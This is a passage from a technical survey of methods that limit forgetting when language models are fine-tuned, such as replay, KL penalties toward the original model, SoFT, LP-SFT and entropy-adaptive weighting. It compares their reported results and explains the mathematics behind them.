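Training on all the data together reached 92.2%. Saved logits beat labels by 17 points with 200 images but by only about one point with 5,120, so soft targets matter most when old examples are scarce. The advantage also nearly disappeared when the network was given the pair of classes to choose between (91.4% against 91.2% with 200 images), because knowing how a class resembles the other eight doesn't help with that choice. A language model chooses among its whole vocabulary, so its task is closer to the ten-class test.

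Dark experience replay protects the abilities that its stored examples represent and leaves other abilities free to change. It needs the old inputs, which people who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have. Saved logits for a full vocabulary take a lot of storage, so if a frozen copy of the earlier model is available, it is easier to store the text and recompute the predictions.

### Why training on a model's own samples is a KL penalty

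When the old data are missing, the original model can write a substitute. Ordinary next-token training on that text turns out to be a noisy form of distillation from the anchor. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to a whole text x. As with single tokens, the cross-entropy equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, written H(p), which training does not change. The cross-entropy here is the average of −ln q(x) over texts drawn from the original model. That average is the usual next-token loss on generated text, so

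E_{x∼p} [−ln q(x)] = KL(p‖q) + H(p)

*Forgetting in Language Models* uses this identity to connect replay with distillation. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models over whole texts equals the sum of their per-token divergences, averaged over the contexts that the original model produces. The replay and distillation losses therefore have the same gradient on average.

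The two losses differ in noise. In the earlier example, the original model gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. At the first step the KL gradient is zero, but a sampled label gives a gradient of q − y. If the sample is A, this is −0.5 for A and +0.3, +0.15 and +0.05 for B, C and D. The four possible gradients cancel when weighted by their probabilities, but a single one has a root-mean-square length of 0.80, and the average of 100 independent ones still has a length of about 0.08. Soft targets remove this noise because the loss then sums over all possible next tokens. The contexts in the generated text are still random, though, and if they include no Python, neither loss directly protects the model's predictions on Python.

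The equivalence requires unaltered samples from the original model, and it breaks in three common situations.

Human-written text follows some other distribution r. The next-token loss on it equals KL(r‖q) plus a constant, so training on it pulls the model towards r and away from its earlier predictions p, unless r and p already match. A KL penalty on the same text compares p with q in every context, so it is still zero for an unchanged model, whoever wrote the text.

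When a few stored samples are repeated many times, the next-token loss is lowest if the model memorises them and gives each stored token a probability of 1. Distillation instead trains the model to match its original probabilities for those tokens.

Filtering the samples changes the target. Suppose an engineer keeps only the samples that pass some check, and the original model passes with probability a. The surviving samples follow the original distribution restricted to passing texts, whose KL divergence from the unrestricted distribution is ln(1/a). If half the samples pass, this is 0.69 nats per text. Training on them teaches the model to pass the check more often, which may be useful but no longer only preserves the original behaviour. Sampling at a temperature below 1 also changes the target, by favouring texts that were already likely.

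### General and generated text in practice

*Forgetting in Language Models* compares the KL penalty with next-token replay, using both real pretraining text and generated text. In one experiment, a model with 205 million parameters was trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty gave the least forgetting on both kinds of text, and next-token replay gave only slightly more. The identity implies this result for a model whose samples resemble its training data.

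The other experiment taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so the researchers used either data from OLMo 3, an open model, or text that Llama generated. When given no question, only the marker that opens a document, Llama wrote things like the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. A KL penalty on either text almost eliminated forgetting. Next-token training on the OLMo text led to more forgetting than no protection, perhaps because the model had to learn another new distribution.

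Riemer and colleagues found that next-token training on substitute web text cut forgetting by about two-thirds, so the effect of this method depends on the model, the text and the settings. They also tried replaying generated text but dropped it because the texts were not diverse enough to make a meaningful difference. Sampling without prompts, as in the Verilog experiment, can narrow the range of topics, which may explain the disagreement.

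The Verilog result is also narrower than "almost eliminated" suggests. The three tests were all multiple choice, the format in which Joshi and colleagues saw the least forgetting. The marker produced documents, possibly without any conversations, so the penalty may have done little to preserve chat behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. An engineer who wants to protect refusals can also apply the KL penalty to text that calls for them, such as a small alignment dataset.

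No choice of text helps a model that has no spare capacity. The same researchers trained a model with six million parameters on 100 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. With a weak penalty, the model learned Spanish but forgot English, and with a strong one, it kept its English but didn't learn enough Spanish. Larger or less heavily trained models could learn Spanish without forgetting English.

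### More pretraining text or a stronger penalty

OpenAI met the choice between replay and a penalty early, when it turned GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model answers customers' prompts and a second model scores the answers. The objective was

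reward − β · ln(q(y|x) / p(y|x)) + γ · ln q(z)

averaged over prompts x, the model's own answers y and pretraining documents z. The β term is a KL penalty towards the model from before this stage, and the γ term is ordinary next-token training on old data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on such training, describes the γ term as keeping the model close to a dataset. The β term keeps it close to another model.

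Without the γ term, the model lost accuracy on several public benchmarks. Some value of γ reversed the declines on DROP and SQuADv2, two reading-comprehension tests, and barely lowered the reward. Raising β lowered the reward significantly and never fully restored accuracy on either test. Using GPT-3 as the anchor gave similar results, so a poor choice of anchor does not seem to explain why raising β failed.

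This result favours replay over that particular penalty, but the two differed in both loss and text. The penalty was computed on answers to customers' prompts, while replay's next-token loss was computed on pretraining documents, which are much more varied. The comparison didn't include a KL penalty on the pretraining documents, so it doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The Verilog experiment suggests that the text may have mattered more than the loss.

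### Rewriting the answers

The engineer can also keep the ordinary loss and change the labels. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7b-chat each task prompt with its reference answer and prompted it to answer in its own words. For mathematics, they kept the reference answer if the model's final result didn't match it. They then fine-tuned the model on the new answers without an anchor. The original model already assigns its own phrasing a fairly high probability, so the gradients are smaller from the start.

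| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Before | Reference answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Tool use (target) | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Tool use | Mathematics | 29.4 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
| Tool use | Programming | 13.4 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| Programming | Programming (target) | 13.4 | 18.9 | 18.3 |
| Programming | Tool use | 19.6 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| Programming | Mathematics | 29.4 | 23.2 | 24.9 |

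Rewriting prevented almost all the forgetting after training on tool use, but only about a quarter of it after training on programming. It reduced performance on the target tasks little or not at all. Retention rose as Yang and colleagues replaced a larger share of the reference answers. The largest effect was on general helpfulness. After training on school mathematics, the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 66% to 23% with reference answers, but was 67% with rewritten ones. Safety recovered less, with the share of safe responses to harmful requests falling from 99.8% to 82.1% with reference answers and to 87.1% with rewritten ones.

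The sampling identity does not apply here, because the model has the reference answer when it writes, which is also how the method can teach anything new. Like a penalty on the task's own text, rewriting protects other contexts only indirectly. It also helps least with problems that the model can't restate correctly, because those keep their reference answers.

### Generated replay against frozen layers

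In *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2024) trained two English-centred chat models on instructions in 11 other languages. For generated replay, they had the original model answer English versions of the instructions and added its answers, equal to 5% or 10% of the new data. They compared this with replaying the dataset's own English answers and with freezing some layers. The scores are averages over several tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

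| Method | Mistral-7B: English / other languages | Llama-3-8B: English / other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before multilingual training | 0.449 / 0.262 | 0.372 / 0.405 |
| No protection | 0.332 / 0.302 | 0.178 / 0.302 |
| Generated answers, 5% | 0.394 / 0.298 | 0.236 / 0.348 |
| Generated answers, 10% | 0.394 / 0.274 | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| Dataset's English answers, 10% | 0.404 / 0.276 | 0.345 / 0.359 |
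| Freezing the layers that earlier tuning changed most | 0.294 / 0.263 | 0.306 / 0.320 |
| Freezing layers by signal-to-noise ratio | 0.363 / 0.237 | 0.329 / 0.261 |

Generated replay did better than freezing on Mistral but worse on Llama. With a different multilingual dataset, freezing by signal-to-noise ratio was the best method on Mistral too. The Llama results are hard to interpret, because training on other languages lowered the model's scores in those languages, and doubling the generated replay made all the results worse. Mistral's score on open-ended English instructions fell from 0.35 to 0.15, a drop that the averages don't show, and no form of replay raised it above 0.17. Aggarwal and colleagues used next-token training throughout, so the experiment does not test a KL penalty on the generated answers.

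### How much old text is enough

Replay is the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), and it is also common when language models learn to process images. With the real pretraining data, very little may be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, in 12 domains. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining text need make up only 1% of the training mixture. In one typical run this came to about 600,000 tokens, and it hardly affected the loss on the new domain. They fitted the pretraining loss after fine-tuning with

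L_after = L_before + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of pretraining text. The other letters are constants fitted to each domain. Because B is large, a small p acts like a much larger model. Using their constants, 1% of old text divides the middle term by about 2 for Wikipedia, 4 for scientific papers and 28 for mathematics problems, the domain least like the pretraining data. For a 41-million-parameter model trained on 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.68 without old text and 0.22 with 1%. For the largest model, the figures are about 0.11 and 0.07. Most of that last 0.07 is E, which Bethune and colleagues attribute to raising the learning rate again after pretraining.

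The 1% rule holds for fresh samples of the data the model learned from, when forgetting is measured by pretraining loss. When the researchers limited the supply of old text, long runs repeated it so often that the model overfitted to it and forgot more. Substitute text seems to be much less efficient. Riemer and colleagues added a whole web passage for every example, and their models still lost 5.4 points on benchmarks, although those models had also been instruction-tuned, and web text does not resemble instruction-tuning data.

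The amount of replay needed also depends on how harsh the later training is. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained on repeated reasoning solutions lost some of that skill when it later trained on general instructions. Replaying its own training texts as 6.25% of each batch removed the loss in a gentle second stage. In harsher tests, replay reduced the loss but left it just above three points, the limit the researchers had set in advance for counting it as prevented.

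Training on old text can even improve performance on the target task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that when general text was mixed in, small models learned as much from their target data as they would have learned from up to 1.87 times as much target data without it. With Llama 3.1 models of eight billion parameters, a substitute for the original pretraining text raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and 2% on questions in Basque. The benefit was greatest when pretraining had included little of the target data. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay steadies the first few training steps and reduces overfitting to a small dataset. Replay also takes more computation, because if half of the training steps use old text, the run needs twice as many steps to cover the same target data.

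## How much of the original prediction to keep at each token

The loss described so far gives the anchor the same weight, λ, at every token. Developers use this form even on very large models. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model of 744 billion parameters with a KL weight of 0.1 throughout.

The weighted average from the earlier worked example shows what a uniform weight does. If the original model gave the label the probability p_label, training settles where the label has

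p_label + (1 − p_label)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, training therefore aims to close half of the gap between the original probability and 1 at every token. This suits few tokens well. If the original model already gave the label a probability of 0.95, there is almost nothing to learn, and raising it further only takes probability from the alternatives. Such tokens can be the great majority. *SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained on recorded sessions at a computer terminal in which 87% of the label tokens already had a probability above 0.9. When the original model was unsure, the label is new information, and the anchor mostly slows learning.

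A label that contradicts a confident prediction is the hard case because it may be a correction, a typing error or an odd choice of words. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that SFT makes its strongest corrections on unlikely labels, whether they are useful or noise. Using a single λ for every token doesn't separate them either, since the model resists both kinds of label when λ is above the threshold derived earlier and learns both when it is below.

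### A minimum probability for the label

SoFT, short for soft-target fine-tuning, builds a separate target for each token. The target, s, is the distribution closest to the original prediction p that gives the label at least a floor probability τ:

minimise KL(s‖p), subject to s_label ≥ τ

If the original already gave the label τ or more, the closest distribution is p itself. Otherwise the label gets exactly τ, since going higher would only increase the divergence, and the remaining 1 − τ has to be divided among the other tokens. Adding a Lagrange multiplier η for that total and setting the derivative for each other token v to zero gives

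ln(s_v/p_v) + 1 + η = 0

The ratio s_v/p_v is therefore the same for every other token. Their original probabilities summed to 1 − p_label, so the solution is

s_label = max(p_label, τ)
s_v = p_v · (1 − s_label)/(1 − p_label)

The same target can be written as a mixture of the label and the original prediction, s = a · label + (1 − a) · p, with

a = max(τ − p_label, 0)/(1 − p_label)

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the loss equals a · (ordinary SFT loss) + (1 − a) · KL(p‖q) + constant. This is the earlier loss with λ = (1 − a)/a, except that λ now varies by token and the two weights always sum to 1.

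If the floor is 0.7 and the original model gave the label a probability of 0.1, the learning weight a is 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. The preservation weight is then 1/3, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5, and every other token keeps a third of its original probability. If the original model had given the label 0.8, a would be zero and the whole loss would go to preservation.

One floor for all the data would teach some answers much harder than others, because some start out much less likely. Jing and colleagues instead fix a gradient budget, g. At the first step SFT pushes the label's logit in proportion to 1 − p_label, and SoFT pushes it in proportion to max(τ − p_label, 0). The budget is the ratio of the two, summed over the tokens of an answer:

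g = Σ max(τ − p_label, 0) / Σ (1 − p_label)

The ratio rises with τ, so a simple search by repeated halving finds the floor that meets the budget for each answer. For an invented answer of four tokens, a floor of 0.7 uses a budget of 0.48. A uniform penalty with λ = 1.07 closes the same share of the total gap:

| Label's original probability | SoFT's learning weight | SoFT's target for the label | Target with a single λ of 1.07 |
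|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

SoFT applies most of the change to the token that the original model got wrong and leaves the first two alone. On the agent data, a budget of 0.3 gave a positive learning weight to only 17–20% of the tokens in customer service, search and tool use. For the rest, the target was the original prediction.

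Jing and colleagues store these targets in advance by keeping the label and the 32 most probable tokens and merging the rest into one entry, much like the "ghost token" described earlier.

### What the SoFT experiments compared

Jing and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 36,000 worked solutions by stronger models, split equally among mathematics, programming, science and general questions. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,252 records of agents serving customers, programming, searching and using tools. They tested the models in each setting on eight benchmarks, four close to the training data and four from other sources. A problem counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the eight benchmark scores.

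| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B, reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 50.76 | 62.91 | 30.11 |
| SFT | 53.46 | 59.46 | 31.58 |
| L2-SP | 52.32 | 62.77 | 27.97 |
| Rho-1 | 51.66 | 48.34 | 32.93 |
| PriFT | 50.49 | 64.64 | 30.97 |
| SoFT | 54.17 | 65.88 | 36.93 |

L2-SP penalises the distance between the old and new weights, while Rho-1 and PriFT select or weight the label tokens. SoFT beat the next best method in all three settings, by 0.7, 1.2 and 4.0 points. It also raised 22 of the 24 individual scores above those of the original models.

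The aggregate score doesn't show how much each method's results varied by task. On terminal tasks, SFT raised the score from 7.33 to 16.00, while SoFT raised it to only 9.33. On a function-calling test, SFT lowered the score from 40.20 to 21.10, while SoFT raised it slightly to 41.36. About half of SoFT's gain in the geometric mean on agent tasks, measured in logarithms, comes from one customer-service benchmark, where its score rose from 20.67 to 48.33.

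The scores in these experiments are weaker evidence about forgetting than they appear, because the four benchmarks from other sources test the same broad skills as the training data, such as school mathematics for a model trained on competition mathematics. These benchmarks measure how well the training generalises, and none of them covers an ability that the data left out, such as refusing harmful requests.

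The baselines also leave out obvious alternatives, including LoRA, a plain KL penalty with a single tuned λ, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, even though Jing and colleagues discuss the last as related work. They cite but don't test *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), which replaces the fixed anchor with a target that moves as the model trains. So the results can't show how much of the gain comes from setting λ token by token and how much from having an output anchor at all.

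SoFT needed a fair amount of tuning. Jing and colleagues chose twelve budgets, one for each of four domains in each of three settings, using about 800 validation examples per setting. The budgets range from 0.15 for general questions on the smallest model to 0.8 for programming on the largest. They also tuned the other methods on validation data, but don't say how many hyperparameter combinations they tried for each. They report no benchmark scores for a single budget shared by all domains.

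On held-out answers, SoFT's KL divergence from the original model was about a tenth of SFT's, partly because the SoFT models moved only a little way towards their own targets. At 1.5 billion parameters, matching the targets would have closed between 15% and 60% of the gap on the label tokens, depending on the domain, but the trained model closed between 4% and 10%. SFT closed about 20%. A shorter or gentler SFT run would also have drifted less, so a comparison at equal drift would have been useful.

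### Preserving only the odds among the alternatives

SoFT limits how likely the label may become, a limit that LP-SFT (local-preserving supervised fine-tuning) removes. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue that the knowledge worth protecting is in the original model's preferences among the other plausible tokens, and that the total probability of those tokens can safely shrink.

The method takes the original model's ten most probable tokens, removes the label if it is among them, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It does the same with the fine-tuned model's probabilities for those tokens and adds the KL divergence between the two to the ordinary loss. For an alternative token i, the gradient of the added term is

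qᵢ/Q − pᵢ/P

where P and Q are the total probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to the alternatives. For the label it is zero. In the earlier worked example, LP-SFT holds A, B and C to their original ratio while the label, D, can rise all the way to 1, instead of stopping at 0.525 as it does under an ordinary KL penalty with λ = 1.

Khanbayov and Kurban considered it a defect that a rescaled loss on the top tokens does not limit how much probability moves elsewhere. LP-SFT is designed to allow this, so its loss does not prevent the alternatives from becoming extremely unlikely together. Wang and colleagues checked for this on mathematics solutions written by the original models. Of the alternatives to which the original model had given a probability of at least 5%, 3.7–13.3% fell below 0.1% after SFT, compared with 0.8–1.8% after LP-SFT.

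The next table gives the average of nine scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the recipe used for Palmyra x6, combines a uniform KL penalty with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). DFT multiplies each label's loss by the model's current probability for that label.

| Model and training data | Before | SFT | Anchored SFT | LP-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
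| Qwen3-14B, mixed | 66.79 | 58.55 | 60.30 | 65.32 |
| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 57.65 | 53.31 | 53.55 | 58.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 36.42 | 33.20 | 31.26 | 33.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 36.42 | 38.52 | 35.13 | 39.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with LoRA, general instructions | 63.45 | 54.04 | 61.07 | 63.76 |

LP-SFT had the best average of any fine-tuned model in every row. On the 72-billion-parameter model, it took 120 GPU-hours, the same as SFT, plus 25 to store the original predictions, while Anchored SFT took 238.

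In the first row, however, the original model beats every fine-tuned one. The training data made Qwen3-14B worse, so a method scores well there mainly by changing the model little. Mathematics is a better test because some of the models improved a lot at it. On a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-4B went from 34.6% to 57.3% with SFT and to 60.7% with LP-SFT, so preservation did not hold it back. Llama went from 8.6% to 31.7% with SFT but only to 25.4% with LP-SFT, though LP-SFT made up for this in the average by losing less in programming and general knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that a stronger original model has preferences more worth keeping. They also trained the smaller models with one learning rate for all methods, so SFT with a lower rate might have closed part of the gap.

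The LP-SFT ablation, which removed parts of the method in turn, is more informative about what a KL penalty alone can do. On Qwen3-4B trained with general instructions, SFT averaged 53.31 and the full method 58.79. A KL term on the ten most probable tokens, with the label left in and no rescaling, reached 57.49. This crude version of the ordinary penalty gave about three-quarters of the improvement, and LP-SFT's two changes accounted for the rest.

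*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) narrows the penalty in a different way, to the vocabulary entries that matter most for safe behaviour.

### Weakening the loss on confident conflicts

Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning does not anchor the model to its earlier predictions. It gives less weight to the loss on tokens where the model is confident, which avoids some of the damage that an anchor would have to counteract. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confident conflicts" for tokens where the label is unlikely and the model's entropy is low, meaning that the model has put nearly all its probability on something else. In a first experiment, ignoring the loss on tokens in the lowest 15% for both label probability and entropy almost eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

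Ignoring tokens entirely also removes things the model should learn. When they discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the mathematics score ended at 65.6, below the 68.3 that the model had before training. The final method therefore multiplies each token's loss by

w = H/ln 20

where H is the entropy of the model's 20 most probable tokens. An even spread over 20 tokens gives a weight of 1. The distribution 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 gives 0.38, and a split of 0.98 and 0.02 gives 0.03. The weight also shrinks the loss on labels that the model already predicts confidently, but those have small gradients anyway.

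Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 mathematics solutions. Each cell below gives the average mathematics score, then the average of three general benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | Entropy-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 69.0 / 79.6 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 36.7 / 70.5 | 39.4 / 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 53.6 / 80.9 | 65.5 / 83.7 |

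The method kept nearly all of SFT's gain in mathematics and prevented between a third and four-fifths of the forgetting. The KL penalty did well only on the smallest model. On the largest, it lost 13 points in mathematics without any benefit. But Diao and colleagues tested the penalty at only one weight, 0.5, and used different training software from the other methods. Riemer and colleagues' results depended heavily on the weight, so this test is weak evidence against the penalty.

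Entropy weighting worked less well when Wang and colleagues used it as a baseline. It beat SFT on the mixed data (60.46 against 58.55) but scored below SFT on Qwen3-4B trained with general instructions (51.87 against 53.31).

Choosing which tokens to weaken is the main difficulty for this family of methods. DFT weakens every unlikely label, whether or not the model is confident. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) gives the most weight to labels of moderate probability. In a comparison over eight to ten combinations of learning rate and training length, this weighting gave a better trade-off between new and old abilities than SFT or DFT, on both chemistry questions and tool use.

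Giving unlikely tokens less weight in training failed when the new behaviour was unlikely. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions that begin with a long reasoning passage between special markers, a format the model had hardly ever produced. Two epochs of plain SFT raised its score on competition problems from 43.7% to 52.4%. The score reached 47.5% with their own method and fell to 38.1% with DFT, and the model didn't learn the format with either. An epoch of SFT followed by an epoch of their method raised the score to 50.9% and gave the best results on a harder test. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across 27 benchmarks: weakening unlikely tokens helps when the original model is already strong in the domain, but the ordinary loss works better when it is weak.

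*PriFT* reports that computing the weights from the frozen original model works better than computing them from the model being trained, as DFT and entropy-adaptive fine-tuning do.

Some of the retention credited to weighting may come from training on fewer tokens. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), full fine-tuning of LLaMA-3-8B on science questions lowered accuracy on four other benchmarks by an average of 6.6 points. Restricting the gradient to 100 token positions reduced that decline to 1.5 points and raised accuracy on the science questions from 72.8% to 76.4%. A fair test of any weighting scheme would include a control that drops the same share of tokens at random.

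### When the confident prediction is out of date

Suppose a company has replaced its chief executive and the fine-tuning data give the new name. Where the name appears, the original model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the old name, 0.001 to the new one and 0.029 to a third. The token looks like a confident conflict, but the label is right. The table shows the probabilities each loss would give the old and new names if training on this context alone ran to convergence, and how large the initial gradient on the new name's logit would be compared with SFT.

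| Method | New name | Old name | First push (SFT = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single λ of 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Single λ of 2 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1 |
| SoFT, floor of 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| SoFT, floor of 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| LP-SFT | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy-adaptive | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DFT | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |

With SoFT, the model learns the correction only if the floor is above about 0.49. With a lower floor, the old name remains more likely than the new one, however often the new one appears in the data. The floor depends on the budget, and the two are almost equal if the name is the only token in the answer that the original model did not already predict. In that case, a budget of 0.3 prevents the model from learning the correction. Nine of the twelve budgets that Jing and colleagues selected are below 0.5. Their answers were long and contained many moderately likely tokens, which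 raises the floor above the budget, but a set of short factual updates would need a much higher budget.

LP-SFT doesn't hinder learning the new name, but it keeps the old name as by far the most likely alternative. This could matter when a question uses wording that the training data didn't cover. Old answers can persist even without a loss term that preserves them. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that after a LoRA update, Qwen3-4B still gave the outdated answer to 9.81% of reworded questions on one set of changed facts.

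Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning allows the correction in principle, and its weight would grow as the model became less sure of the old name. But the first updates are so weak that training may end before the weight grows. In the experiments by Diao and colleagues, the loss on low-entropy tokens stayed roughly level throughout training. They say that the method is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts, and that it will protect a model's confident errors along with its knowledge. DFT's first update is fifty times weaker than that of entropy-adaptive fine-tuning.

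None of the three main papers tests a changed fact, so these are predictions from the losses. Outdated beliefs can't be distinguished from sound ones by their probabilities alone. As a precaution, an engineer who knows which examples are corrections should mark them and train on them with the ordinary loss or a high floor.

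## Whether staying close to the original outputs predicts retention

Distillation from the anchor can prevent forgetting only if models whose outputs change less also forget less. That claim combines several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- Some models that do the target task well have outputs close to the original model's.
- Across training runs, models with a smaller KL divergence from the original forget less.
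- The change on the target task's text is a fair guide to the change on other text.
- The average change is a fair guide to the changes that matter.
- Using a penalty to hold the outputs close causes retention.

The best-known evidence for the first two comes from a comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning in which the language models were trained without an anchor.

### The experiments in *RL's Razor*

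In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning on the language tasks, they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They set the reward to 1 for success and 0 for failure and used no KL penalty. They measured forgetting in the language models with six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and in the robot model with a test of opening and closing drawers.

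The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between retaining old abilities and learning the new task. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics. Larger Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off under SFT on chemistry.

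The SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from much stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so the experiment also compares training on a model's own text with training on text from other sources. The size of the gap may also depend on tuning. In the comparison by Joshi and colleagues described earlier, SFT limited to three points of forgetting produced about the same gains in chemistry and tool use as on-policy training.

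Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any method, and settled on KL(p‖q), from the original model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over the target task's prompts. An anchor applied to the task's own text penalises almost the same quantity.

Because reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of compute, they did most of this search on a small image network. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, so that any even digit was a correct label for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one. They then fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The sweep gave about 500 results per method, including mid-run checkpoints. For each quantity, the table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained (R², where 1 is a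 perfect fit).

| Change between original and fine-tuned network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(p‖q) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared-distance (L2) measure between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted or spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 or L2 | 0.52–0.55 |

The sparsity of the weight changes did not help predict retention either. Reinforcement learning appeared to leave most weights unchanged only because the 16-bit number format rounded away small changes, and the sparsity disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

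The fit with forward KL was looser for the language models (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

The most informative experiment used SFT on labels drawn from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original network's, as measured by reverse KL. Suppose any even label counts as correct for an even digit, and the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. A network that always answers "0" is perfectly accurate, and so is one that gives each even label 0.20, but the reverse KL from the original is 1.71 for the first and 0.11 for the second. In general, the closest perfectly accurate distribution keeps the original probabilities of the correct labels, rescaled to sum to 1. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.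 SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting. So in this setting, the distribution the network learned mattered more than the algorithm.

### Forward and reverse KL with two peaks

The order of the two distributions matters most when the target has more than one peak. Suppose a target distribution puts 0.49 on a formal answer, 0.49 on a casual one and 0.02 on a garbled mixture of the two:

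| | Formal | Garbled | Casual | Forward KL(target‖model) | Reverse KL(model‖target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Model on one peak | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Model spread across both | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Forward KL averages over the target's samples, so it becomes very large when the model misses one of the target's peaks. Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples, so it becomes large when the model produces garbled text but can stay small when the model misses a peak.

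SFT minimises forward KL with the training data as the target. Distillation from the anchor usually minimises forward KL with the anchor as the target, although Riemer and colleagues used the reverse order. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, derives. Its target is the original distribution tilted towards high rewards:

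π*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r is the reward, β the weight of the penalty and Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the definition of reverse KL gives

KL(q‖π*) = KL(q‖p) − E_q[r]/β + ln Z

Multiplying by −β gives the usual objective, reward minus β times the KL penalty, plus a constant. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Such a penalty barely limits the model's accuracy, but it preserves the relative odds among correct answers.

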